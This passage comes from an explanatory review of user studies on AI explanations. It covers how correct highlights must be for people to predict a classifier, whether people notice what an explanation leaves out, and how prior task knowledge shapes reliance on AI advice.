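A correctness of 55% means that every highlight was off by almost half its width, not that 55% of the explanations were right. The colours, noise and width stayed the same at all four correctness levels, and each participant saw only one level.

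### Could the highlight give away the class?

The researchers placed the feature independently of its class and drew the highlight the same way for peaks and valleys, so someone who looked only at the highlight's position or shape would have an even chance of naming the right class.

The curves contain no other clue, such as one class being rougher than the other. Turning a class A curve upside down gives an equally likely class B curve, so the classes differ only in what points up and what points down. If there were a hidden clue, people could learn it instead of the intended feature, a risk that Baer (2026) warns about for models in *xaitimesynth*.

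Small sets of curves can still contain patterns by accident. Training used ten curves of each class. With random placement, at least seven of the ten class A features would fall in the same half of the curve in about one such set in three. A participant might mistake this for the rule, and some did say that the AI went by the location of the highlights. But the pattern would help them in the test only if the test curves happened to share it, so it is more likely to have lowered scores than raised them.

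The main worry about the last-word experiment by González and colleagues is that people could have copied a highlighted word. This design rules that out, because a person who scores well above 50% must have connected the shape of the curve to the class. She also can't have relied on the task intuitions that Chen and colleagues describe, since she had no reason to expect peaks in one class and valleys in the other.

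### Forty predictions and five comparisons

Baer and colleagues recruited people with at least a bachelor's degree on Prolific, and most of them finished the study in about 12 minutes. In each of 20 training trials, participants saw a curve with its highlight, predicted whether the AI would answer A or B, and then saw its answer. The 20 test trials were the same but didn't show the AI's answer. The highlights stayed on the screen, so the test measures whether people can predict the AI's answer while looking at an explanation.

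Before collecting data, the researchers registered five comparisons and two tests for each. They would test whether accuracy was lower at the lower level of correctness, and whether they could rule out a drop of 10 percentage points (two extra errors in 20 trials) or more.

Average simulation accuracy at each level was as follows, with intervals that we can calculate from the published averages and standard deviations:

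| Correctness | People | Average accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 62% to 76% |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 57% to 68% |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 51% to 58% |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 49% to 56% |

The registered comparisons gave these results:

| Comparison | Change in points | 95% interval | Drop detected? | Drop of 10 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 | No (p = .059) | No |
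| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Yes (p < .001) | No |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Yes (p < .001) | No |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Yes (p = .006) | No |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 | No (p = .232) | Yes (p = .001) |

The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, but all three drops they detected would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which here requires p < .01. The comparison of 85% with 100% is inconclusive, so slightly misplaced highlights may have lowered people's performance by 15 points or not at all.

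Baer and colleagues think there is a threshold between 100% and 70% correctness below which further errors make little difference. The evidence for this is thin. Accuracy fell about as much between 100% and 85% correctness as between 85% and 70%, so it may simply have declined steadily until it reached chance. The 70% group was already at 54.4% accuracy, so a further drop of 10 points would have put the 55% group at 44%, which is below chance. The test was therefore almost certain to rule out such a drop. In an easier task, where the 70% group still scored well, reducing correctness to 55% might matter a great deal.

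The highlight's usefulness also does not fall evenly as its correctness drops. Suppose the peak is a triangle, and a participant answers A whenever the middle of the highlighted stretch is higher than the average of its two ends. With a perfectly placed highlight, she would be right about 99% of the time, because the random walk seldom bends enough to hide the feature. She would be right about 91% of the time at 85% correctness and about 60% of the time at 70%. At 55% she would usually be wrong, because the highlight might start near the top of the peak and run past its foot, making the stretch look more like a dip.

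Real participants could look beyond the edge of the highlight, and the 55% group scored close to chance, so few can have followed this rule so literally. Baer and colleagues caution that even someone who knew the rule might not score 100%, because the random walk can mask the feature. By the 99% estimate, this effect is tiny, so it can't explain why people with fully correct highlights averaged only 69%.

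### Who learned to predict the AI

Few participants scored near that average. With fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 participants (45%) got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right. Someone guessing has a 0.6% chance of doing that, so we would expect fewer than one such score if all 51 had guessed. Most of the others were near chance. For instance, if the 23 averaged 90%, the remaining 28 would have averaged about 52%.

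In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. If everyone had guessed, individual scores would have had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The actual standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5, compared with 23.7 in the fully correct group. Most people in the two lower groups had probably learned nothing that helped them predict the AI, although 37% of people in the 55% group agreed that they understood how it worked. Less correct highlights therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI at all, rather than lowering everyone's score by a few points.

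Some people caught on quickly during training. In the fully correct group, running average accuracy was reliably above 50% from the seventh trial onwards. In the other groups, the interval around this average included 50% throughout. However, the running average counts every earlier guess, so it barely reflects late learning. Someone who guessed on ten trials and then got the next ten right would finish on only about 75%. The 85% group was clearly above chance in the test, so some of its members may have worked something out towards the end of training.

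It isn't clear why more than half of the people with fully correct highlights failed. Colin and colleagues offer a possible reason from their own experiment with two species of fox, in which no heatmap helped. A heatmap shows which part of an image the model uses, but not which feature of that part matters. If it marks a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model uses their width or their pointedness. Participants in the curve experiment likewise had to work out that the direction of the bump mattered, rather than its slope, roughness or place on the curve. Six people in the fully correct group wrote only about the highlights and never mentioned the curve. They may not have realised that they were supposed to look at the curve under the highlights.

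### Saying what the AI looked for

After the test, participants described in their own words the pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders sorted the answers into three categories. They coded an answer as correct if it named localised peaks or valleys, and as incorrect if it named something else, such as a trend, the amount of variation, or the location of the highlights. The third category was for answers that gave no pattern or described only the heatmap. The coders agreed on 173 of the 200 answers and settled the rest by discussion.

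| Correctness | Right rule | Wrong pattern | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 (27%) | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 17 (33%) | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 4 (8%) | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 2 (4%) | 33 | 13 |

The descriptions support the main result, because the rule was the same in every group and far more people found it when the highlights were accurate. But even with perfect highlights, only about a quarter of participants could state the rule, although it fits in one short sentence.

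In the fully correct group, we can compare what people wrote with how well they predicted:

| Description | 16 or more right | Fewer than 16 right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rule | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Wrong pattern | 9 | 22 | 31 |
| No pattern | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Of the 14 people who stated the rule, 12 could also predict the AI, but 11 of the 23 accurate predictors named the wrong pattern or none. The number of people who appear to have understood the AI is therefore 23 if judged by scores alone, 14 if judged by descriptions alone, and 12 if both are required. With so few people, these proportions are rough, and the true share of accurate predictors who can state the rule could be anywhere from a third to 70%.

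The opposite mismatch also occurred at 85% correctness, where only eight of the seventeen people who stated the right rule got 16 or more right. A person who knows that peaks mean class A still has to find the right peak, and a misplaced highlight may lead her to a natural peak next to it. Another reason, Baer and colleagues suggest, is that the coders could count a brief mention of "peaks" as correct even if the writer hadn't fully grasped the rule.

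### What the accurate predictors had learned

The nine people who predicted well but named the wrong pattern must have learned to connect some property of the curve with the AI's output. They are very unlikely to have been lucky, and they couldn't have copied the answer from the highlight or known it beforehand.

Some participants may have learned the right rule but described it badly. Suppose one noticed that the curve rises as it enters the highlighted region in class A and falls in class B. A triangular peak adds 1 to the curve over its first 15 points, while the random walk typically moves by only 0.58 over that distance, so she would classify about 96% of the curves correctly. If she then wrote "class A goes up", the coders would probably have labelled this a trend and marked it wrong, even though she was describing the left half of the peak. A trend across the whole highlighted region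 would not have helped her tell the classes apart, because the peak ends at the level where it began.

Others may have learned a rule that usually gives the same answer as the AI's. For example, a person could check whether the highlighted part of the curve is higher or lower than the rest. A peak raises the curve, so by a rough calculation this rule would be right about 70% of the time if she judged the average height of the highlighted part, and about 85% if she judged the height at its centre. She would go wrong when a valley interrupted a high part of the curve.

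The person who watches the curve climb has learned the AI's rule without putting it into words, but the one who compares heights has learned a substitute. Her score would fall if the AI were given curves with larger swings.

Baer and colleagues similarly write that people who predicted accurately but named the wrong feature may have learned to use the explanation without learning how the AI decides, or may have been unable to put their knowledge into words. They recommend interviews, or asking people to think aloud while they predict. Specially designed test curves would also help, and wouldn't depend on how well people express themselves. For example, if a valley sits in the highest part of a curve, someone who compares heights will answer A, while someone who follows the AI's rule will answer B.

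### No group without highlights

Everyone in the experiment saw highlights, so there was no group without explanations to serve as a baseline. This doesn't weaken the comparison between the four groups, because the researchers assigned people at random and gave every group the same kind of curves and the same amount of practice and feedback. Only the position of the highlights differed. The 16.5-point gap between the fully correct group and the 55% group is therefore good evidence that people learned from what the highlights showed, and not just from practice or from paying more attention to a coloured picture.

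We can't tell from the experiment how much the explanations helped compared with having none. Chance is the right baseline for someone who has learned nothing, but people might learn something from the curves and feedback alone. The added peak or valley is sometimes the largest bump on the curve, so someone who judged each curve by its largest bump could do somewhat better than chance.

If people without highlights averaged 52%, fully correct highlights would have added 17 points and badly placed ones would have had no effect. If people without highlights averaged 60%, correct highlights would have added only 9 points, and badly placed ones would have lowered scores by drawing attention away from the feature. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these happened.

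The study by Colin and colleagues included both kinds of comparison group, one with no heatmaps and one with heatmaps unrelated to the model. The results are mixed, although the researchers concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none. After the last training session, accuracy with unrelated heatmaps was 10 points lower than with no heatmaps for the foxes, less than 2 points lower for the huskies and wolves, and slightly higher for the leaves.

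Another limit is that the AI was always right. A participant who learned that peaks mean class A learned both the model's rule and the correct answer to the task, and she had no earlier belief to give up. On a familiar task, she might have had to accept that a model relies on something she considers irrelevant. Baer and colleagues propose an experiment that separately varies whether the AI and the explanation are correct. It could include an AI that has picked up a spurious pattern and a heatmap that accurately marks it, to see whether people notice that the AI's reasoning is flawed.

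## Questions that check what users took from an explanation

Some people in the curve experiment predicted the AI's answers well but named the wrong rule, so researchers can't tell from a prediction score alone what people took from the highlights. They can instead ask directly what an explanation contains, what follows from it and what it leaves open. These questions take longer than asking people to rate how well they understand, but in Hase and Bansal's study ratings did not predict which explanations were useful. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) also found, in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, that people lower their ratings of their own understanding once they see how badly they predict the model.

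### Ratings before and after a test

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand how things work. People asked to explain how a bicycle or the tides work rate their knowledge lower afterward. The illusion is weaker for plain facts, such as the names of capitals. One suggested cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they also know how the parts work together. Chromik and colleagues suspected that a list of features with scores would give people the same false sense that they understand a model.

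Their participants played private lenders on a website where people ask strangers for loans. A random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees, estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven features. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a table, with explanations from SHAP, a feature attribution method. SHAP divides the gap between one borrower's estimated risk and the average (32% here) among the borrower's features. Red cells marked features that raised the estimate, and blue cells marked features that lowered it. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's estimated risk by 7 points. Participants could also load other requests, or make one up and see the model's output.

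Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 online workers took part alone. The online workers first looked at the model's outputs without explanations. Everyone then explored the SHAP table, wrote a description of how the model worked, answered eight prediction questions and saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant they also thought they knew how the features interacted.

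| Average rating after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing outputs only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing a description | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing a description significantly lowered ratings only in the moderated group, whose members spent more time on every task. The prediction questions didn't lower ratings in either group. The online workers became less confident only when they learned their scores, which averaged 2.66 correct answers out of eight. The moderated group averaged 2.85, and guessing would give 1.86.

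Ratings clearly fell, but the study doesn't show that the explanations caused the illusion. Online workers already rated themselves at 4.33 after seeing only the outputs, and explanations raised that by 0.42. We can't tell whether the increase was justified, because nobody answered the prediction questions without first seeing explanations.

The test was also demanding. Six of the questions asked for the model's output as one of five ranges, so a participant who expected a risk of 38% when the model's output was 42% picked the wrong range and got no credit. On average, answers were only a little more than one range away from the correct one. Someone who rated herself 4 because she knew roughly which features mattered could have been right about the features and still scored badly.

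### From single cases to a general picture

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they explored the table. They began by scanning the colours for patterns. One soon decided that credit history affected the output independently of the other features, then loaded more requests and found an exception. Participants often followed up exceptions like this by copying the odd request into the simulator and changing one value at a time, or by comparing it with another request.

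All six participants realised that the features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some struggled to tell when an odd case justified a general rule. Participants' knowledge of the task also affected what they remembered. When an effect contradicted their expectations, they looked for a short phrase to remember it by, such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk. That does not make sense." These phrases sometimes left out another feature that mattered, such as gender. Some also assumed that increasing a feature would always move the risk in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when it didn't.

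### What the explanation leaves open

A wrong prediction doesn't reveal which of these steps went wrong. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked about the explanation itself. They told 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, that a model classified patients as having a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The model was either a decision tree or a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

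- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of the model's outputs for one patient as two features varied and the others stayed the same
- a counterfactual explanation, giving the smallest change that would have reversed the output
- the model itself, as a tree or an equation.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement was about information the explanation gave. The other was about information it left out, so its correct answer was always "cannot infer".

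With the decision tree's bar chart, for example, the second statement was that raising a person's body mass index (BMI) and age would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart shows how much the model relies on each feature, but not whether increasing that feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. Most people know that diabetes is more common among older and heavier people, so "true" is a tempting answer.

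| Explanation | Correct on stated information | Correct on unspecified information |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | 27% |

Xuan and colleagues report the 39%, and we can work out the other three figures in the last column from their regression coefficients. The same method reproduces the column for stated information. Guessing among the three answers would score 33%, so people did worse than chance with three of the four explanations.

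Participants may have been reluctant to choose "cannot infer", perhaps because people expect a quiz question to have an answer. On average, they chose it for 1.875 of the eight statements. Based on the table, about 1.1 of those choices were correct, and the other 0.8 were for statements that could be answered from the explanation. So participants chose "cannot infer" for about 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong, barely distinguishing between the two kinds of statement.

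Participants' confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 72.4 for stated information and 66.7 for unspecified information. People who were right about stated information were more confident than those who were wrong. For unspecified information, those who were wrong tended to be more confident, and the difference was significant for feature importance and the model itself.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. The evidence for this is weaker than for their finding that people overlook gaps, because it comes from only four explanations, each with its own questions. People scored lowest on stated information with the model itself, but on unspecified information they scored only a few points higher with it than with the map. People who did well on questions about stated information also did not do significantly worse on questions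 about unspecified information.

### Reading a chart and knowing a model

The 85% for the map is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. One statement was that raising a patient's glucose to 135 and BMI to 36, with everything else unchanged, would change the output from low risk to high risk. The map displays the output at every point, so a participant can judge this statement by finding the right spot, without simulating the counterfactual herself. Her correct answer doesn't show that she could predict the output without the map, or for a patient with different blood pressure, whose map might look different. A bar chart requires even less, since she can see from the longest bar that glucose matters most without knowing whether a glucose level of 140 leads to a high-risk output.

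The counterfactual questions also required some reasoning. According to one patient's explanation, the output would have been low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29, with a note that this was the smallest possible change. Participants had to judge whether a BMI of 29 would have been enough by itself. It would not, because then the smallest change would have been to the BMI alone. Participants had to infer this from the explanation, so they could understand every word and still get the question wrong.

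Wrong answers about information the explanation doesn't give are ambiguous too. A participant who says that a higher BMI and age will raise the predicted risk may think that long bars mean higher risk. Or she may realise that the chart doesn't show direction and supply it from what she knows about diabetes. Because the model learned from real patient data, she may well be right about it. She would then fail the comprehension question but pass a simulation test on the same point. Someone who correctly answered "cannot infer", meanwhile, might have no idea what the model would do.

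Researchers could separate these errors by showing half the participants the same chart with the features labelled A and B. If more people in that group chose "cannot infer", the others had probably relied on what they already knew about the task. Any errors that remained with the A and B labels would more likely come from mistaken ideas about how the chart works.

### A chatbot that points out the gap

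Interviews in a later study, *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), suggest that people often misunderstand explanations. The researchers showed nine people explanations of a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One kind, individual conditional expectation (ICE), draws a curve for each feature showing how one applicant's score would change if only that feature changed. When the researchers asked which features had most affected the applicant's current score, all nine answered from the curves. One chose the on-time payment rate because it had the steepest curve, a mistake that didn't depend on any belief about credit. A steep curve shows that changing the feature would make a difference, not how much its present value contributed to the score.

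Feature attributions led to a different mistake. One person saw that three features had lowered the score and concluded that those features' values were too low and should be raised. Seeing several explanations side by side didn't reliably correct such errors, because people kept using the one they found most intuitive and took any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. When a user asks a question that the current explanation can't answer, the chatbot says why and then shows another explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, about half of whom saw SHAP feature attributions while the others saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group saw only explanations, one also used a limited chatbot that said why a question couldn't be answered but showed no further explanation, and one also used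 the full version.

Participants first studied two applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Participants then answered ten questions about the explanations for two new applicants, without the chatbot. Four questions had answers in the explanation. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants gave that response to those six.

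| | Explanation only | Limited chatbot | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

All the differences within each row are statistically significant. A possible objection is that chatbot users had merely got into the habit of answering "cannot tell". More than three-quarters of their own questions to the chatbot had gone beyond the explanation on the screen, so they had often read that it couldn't help. But that habit would have cost them marks on the four answerable questions, and they did better on those too. With feature attributions, accuracy on answerable questions was 67.6% without a chatbot, 79.2% with the limited version and 80.4% with the full one. With ICE curves, the full chatbot raised it by 13.4 points. (The paper's combined scores don't always match these separate ones. For example, 67.6% on four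 questions and 28.7% on six would average 44.3%, not the 49.3% it reports.)

The guidance reduced unsupported inferences, but people who had used the full chatbot still made them on more than a third of the unanswerable questions. They learned mainly about the explanations rather than about the model. For example, they could learn that ICE curves can't rank features, which is true for any model. Participants also never had to give an output that the explanation couldn't supply.

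The scoring could penalise participants for knowing about the model. One question asked whether a certain feature was the most important one for all applicants. Neither kind of explanation can show this, so a participant who had learned the true answer from the chatbot would lose the mark for giving it.

### Giving every group the same information

The chatbot groups had other advantages besides guidance. They received more information and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for people who saw only explanations. The full chatbot also showed explanations that the limited version didn't. No group saw these extra explanations without being told why the first one fell short, so we can't tell how much that warning contributed to the full chatbot's results. A printed list of what each explanation can't show might have worked as well as a conversation.

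A difference in how much information users saw can easily be mistaken for a difference in how well they understood it. Suppose one group sees a single counterfactual explanation for each of ten cases, while another uses an interactive display to generate 20 for each. If the second group is better at naming the features that affect the output, the designers may credit the interactive display. But that group saw 200 examples of how the model behaves instead of ten, and might have learned just as much from a printed list of the same examples.

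Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in a 2026 laboratory experiment with 64 students in Karlsruhe (*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*). They used artificial data with features called A to F and gave the letters no meaning, so task knowledge was of little use. The output, F, depended on A, B and C but not on D and E, which were related to each other.

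Students had 30 minutes to study ten cases and could request counterfactual explanations, ten at a time, as often as they liked. The program had settings for how readily each feature could change, including whether it could change at all. It always used the same settings for one group and varied them randomly for another. The third group controlled them with sliders.

| | Fixed settings | Random settings | Sliders |
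|---|---|---|---|
| Test score out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |

Test scores did not differ significantly between students with sliders and students with fixed settings. With about 21 students in each group, the results are compatible with sliders raising the average score by up to roughly 0.6 points or lowering it by up to 1.2, so a large benefit is unlikely. The score combined naming the features that affect F and answering five prediction questions. Students with sliders did slightly worse at naming features and slightly better at prediction, but neither difference was significant.

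Students with fixed settings rated their understanding significantly higher than students with sliders did, though they had learned no more. Kölmel and colleagues see this as consistent with the illusion of explanatory depth. Frustration may also have contributed, since it was highest among the students with sliders and could have made them feel they understood less.

The groups had similar opportunities to get information, but students with sliders selected cases and requested explanations about twice as often as those with fixed settings. They could also hold chosen features constant, which gave them some counterfactual explanations that the fixed settings might never produce. If anything, these differences should have favoured the sliders, so they can't explain why the sliders brought no clear benefit.

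A stricter control would pair the students. One would use the sliders, and her partner would see the same counterfactual explanations in the same order without choosing them. If the first student still learned more, the benefit would have to come from making the choices. Researchers could test the Explanation Navigator in the same way, by having one person question the chatbot and another read the conversation.

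## Using prior knowledge to decide when to follow a model

Hidden feature names, invented animals and unlabelled curves keep participants from relying on what they already know. But most people who use a model in real life know something about the task. According to Chen, Feng and colleagues' theorem, explanations derived from the model alone can improve decisions only when combined with such knowledge. A test that removes task knowledge may therefore fail to measure the main way explanations help people in practice.

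### Three reasons to overrule a model

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) listened to 26 people think aloud as they decided whether to follow an AI. Half of them judged from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and guessed which each person was: a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

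Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases in a new order, with the AI's output and an explanation, and gave a final answer for each. The AI was wrong on six of the 16. The explanation was a LIME feature attribution for eight cases and, for the other eight, the two most similar cases from the model's training data, each with the model's output and the true answer.

The researchers found three kinds of intuition in what people said, and people could use each to overrule the AI. The simplest was a strong opinion about the right answer. One participant thought that truck drivers who haul private goods earn well because the job is tough, and said, "So I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." People with weaker opinions tended to study the explanation more closely and follow the AI if they found nothing wrong with it.

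Participants also used their intuitions about features to look for flaws in the AI's reasoning. The AI classed one person as a teacher, but a participant noticed that the person's biography mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, as did the two similar biographies on the screen. Both of those belonged to professors, so the participant correctly rejected "teacher".

The third kind of intuition was about the limits of AI. Some participants distrusted outputs that seemed to depend on gender, and others thought an AI would handle unusual cases badly. Most also treated the AI's mistakes on the similar cases as a warning. One said the AI's outputs for those cases were "completely off from the actual income".

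Intuitions could also mislead people. In six cases, a participant and the AI were both right at first, but the participant switched to a wrong answer after seeing a feature attribution. This happened mainly because the participants disagreed with a detail, such as the exact weight of one feature.

### Why similar cases helped

The AI's accuracy on the chosen cases was 62.5%. Participants' accuracy was as follows:

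| | Alone | With feature attributions | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Showing people similar cases raised accuracy by 10 points for income (p = .07) and 11 points for biographies (p = .04), compared with having them work alone. Feature attributions made no significant difference. Valerie Chen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because the sample was small.

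Since every participant had already answered alone, the published counts also show how the AI changed people's answers. This table combines the two tasks:

| | Correct alone | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions, AI right | 73% | 88% |
| Feature attributions, AI wrong | 40% | 21% |
| Similar cases, AI right | 68% | 88% |
| Similar cases, AI wrong | 49% | 44% |

People did equally well with both types of explanation when the AI was right, so the whole difference comes from cases where it was wrong. With feature attributions, people who had been right on their own followed the AI's wrong answer in 18 cases. In eight of these they said they had only a weak view, in six they found the explanation convincing, and in four they followed the AI even though they disagreed with the explanation. One participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less".

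Similar cases seem to have helped mostly by showing people when the AI had misjudged both of them. This happened in 23 of the 78 cases where the AI was wrong. People got 15 of these 23 right alone and 20 with the AI's help. On the other 55, they went from 23 right to 14, a drop much like the one with feature attributions. In this study, whenever the AI had misjudged both similar cases, its output on the case at hand was also wrong.

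This signal shows how well the model does on cases like this one, not how it decides, and it depends on true answers from outside the model. Someone who knew nothing about incomes could have used it by reversing the AI's output whenever the AI was wrong on both similar cases. Valerie Chen and colleagues likewise expect similar cases to be especially useful to people with little task knowledge. The five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5%. But the researchers picked them for their low scores, so we would expect some improvement from regression to the mean.

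With similar cases, people and the AI together did better than either alone. That result depends on how often the AI was wrong, and the researchers deliberately included many errors. On ordinary test data, the two models were right about 81% and 75% of the time. If people treated correct and incorrect outputs as they did in the study, they would score about 81% and 76% on such data, about the same as if they had copied the model. The study also had no group that saw the AI's outputs without explanations, so we can't tell how much the outputs alone helped.

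### Two questions about the same plates of food

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simulation test with a real decision. Both online experiments used 24 photos of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer after seeing its explanation and the plate's true fat content. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, without being told the true figure. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw only its answer, and 18 had no AI.

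Everyone who received explanations saw two types. "Inductive" explanations showed four plates that the AI treated as similar. "Deductive" explanations listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions overall | 64% | 64% |
| Correct when the explanation contained errors | 40% | 41% |
| Participants who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
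| **Deciding for oneself** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Participants who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |

The prediction experiment alone would suggest that the two types of explanation work equally well and that people prefer similar plates. In real decisions, people who saw similar plates were much better at catching the AI's errors (p = .01), but most people preferred the ingredient lists. Trust changed in the same way as preference. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

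Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. People have to think about an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but they can make their own decision while barely looking at the explanation. Participants in the prediction experiment rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. The researchers suspect that people making real decisions avoided this work by accepting the AI's answer.

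The contrast in accuracy is less clear than the contrast in preference. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation in either experiment. Scores on the AI's errors did diverge, but a correct response meant reproducing the error in the prediction experiment and rejecting it in the decision experiment. Seeing similar plates could help people notice an error without helping them predict it.

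The prediction scores are also weak evidence that anyone understood the AI. Participants knew the true fat content, so they would have scored 75% by always giving the true answer, but they scored only 64%. The study had no group that predicted the AI's answers without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped.

In the decision experiment, explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74%. People without the AI scored only 46%, no better than guessing, so they were poor at estimating fat. But catching the AI's errors often took more basic knowledge, such as recognising the food. The AI once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who recognised the churros could see that the AI's "similar" plates showed a different food.

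### What people say while they think

Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud in person while making the real decisions. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction experiment. If these 11 had shared the preferences of the online participants who made real decisions, the chance of eight or more preferring the similar plates would have been about 2%. The researchers suspect that talking made people examine the explanations more carefully. The setting may also have mattered, since these were mostly graduate students in a laboratory and the others were paid online workers.

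Talking through their decisions may also have made the participants in Valerie Chen and colleagues' study unusually thoughtful. If so, the drop in accuracy with feature attributions is even more striking.

Think-aloud reports are good evidence of what people notice and which arguments occur to them. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown that one participant gave truck drivers' pay as a reason for ignoring the AI. But the reports can't establish that a stated reason caused the decision. That participant may have felt immediately that the AI was wrong and thought of truck drivers' pay afterwards. People may also leave out whatever they recognise too quickly to put into words. Valerie Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the three kinds of intuition. They also recorded people's thoughts only in the second round, so we don't know how participants reached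 their first answers.

Researchers could test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. They could show other participants the same income record with a lower-paid job in place of truck driver, and see whether fewer of them overrule the AI. They could also compare participants who talked as they worked with a group that worked in silence, to see whether talking changed people's decisions.

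### Familiar claims

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether people treat an AI's fact-checking verdict differently when they already know something about the claim. They showed 208 people a language model's verdicts on eight claims, such as that one scone can contain a third of a day's recommended calories. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two documents that the model had used as evidence, and two of the three groups also saw written explanations. Participants then chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

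Warren and colleagues had planned to ask whether each claim was true. In trial sessions, however, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI, because they could answer without it. The researchers changed the question to direct attention to the AI, and told participants to disregard anything they already knew.

Participants still cited their own knowledge for 20.3% of their decisions. They did so significantly more often when they had some knowledge of the claim (t(384) = 6.87, p < .001). But familiarity did not significantly change how often they used the AI's verdict. Combining the three groups, we find that they used it for 53% of the claims they knew something about and 56% of the rest.

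Knowledge may still have affected people's decisions. Suppose people accept 72% of correct verdicts and 40% of wrong ones on unfamiliar claims, but 80% and 26% on familiar claims. Their average acceptance would be 56% on unfamiliar claims and 53% on familiar ones, as in the study, although they would be much better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones on familiar claims. To check for this, the researchers would have to report the effect of familiarity separately for correct and wrong verdicts.

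Most of the familiarity was also vague. In only 2.5% of cases, participants were confident they already knew whether the claim was true. In about a quarter, they had only come across something similar.

Access to evidence may have made prior knowledge less important. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes this experiment and reports that people used the AI's verdict 50% of the time when they said they had relied on the evidence, and 64% of the time when they had not. But people chose whether to rely on the evidence, and they may have turned to it because they already doubted the verdict.

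### Should a test remove task knowledge?

Buçinca and colleagues argue that researchers should test people and AI together on the decisions they will really make. On this view, a person who recognises churros and rejects the AI's answer is using the explanation as its designers intended. A test that kept her from recognising the food would be a poor measure of how useful the explanation is.

Removing task knowledge can also make an explanation meaningless. In the prediction experiment, the AI once mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon. A participant who saw "avocados" and "bacon" in the ingredient list could predict that the AI would overestimate the fat only if she knew that these foods are fatty. She needs this task knowledge to understand what the explanation implies, so it doesn't replace the explanation here.

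The argument for removing task knowledge is that otherwise we can't tell what people learned. In Valerie Chen and colleagues' study, participants gave the right answer 50 times when the AI was wrong. In 37 of those cases they had already been right on their own, so they may have just kept their first answer, which was a good decision but didn't require knowing anything about the model.

The better test depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to know whether explanations help its doctors should test the doctors on realistic cases, let them use everything they know, and compare them with doctors who see only the AI's outputs. If the explanations lead to better decisions, it may not matter much whether the doctors can describe how the model works. But if the developer claims that doctors understand the model, good decisions aren't enough evidence, because they could come from the doctors'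 medical knowledge.

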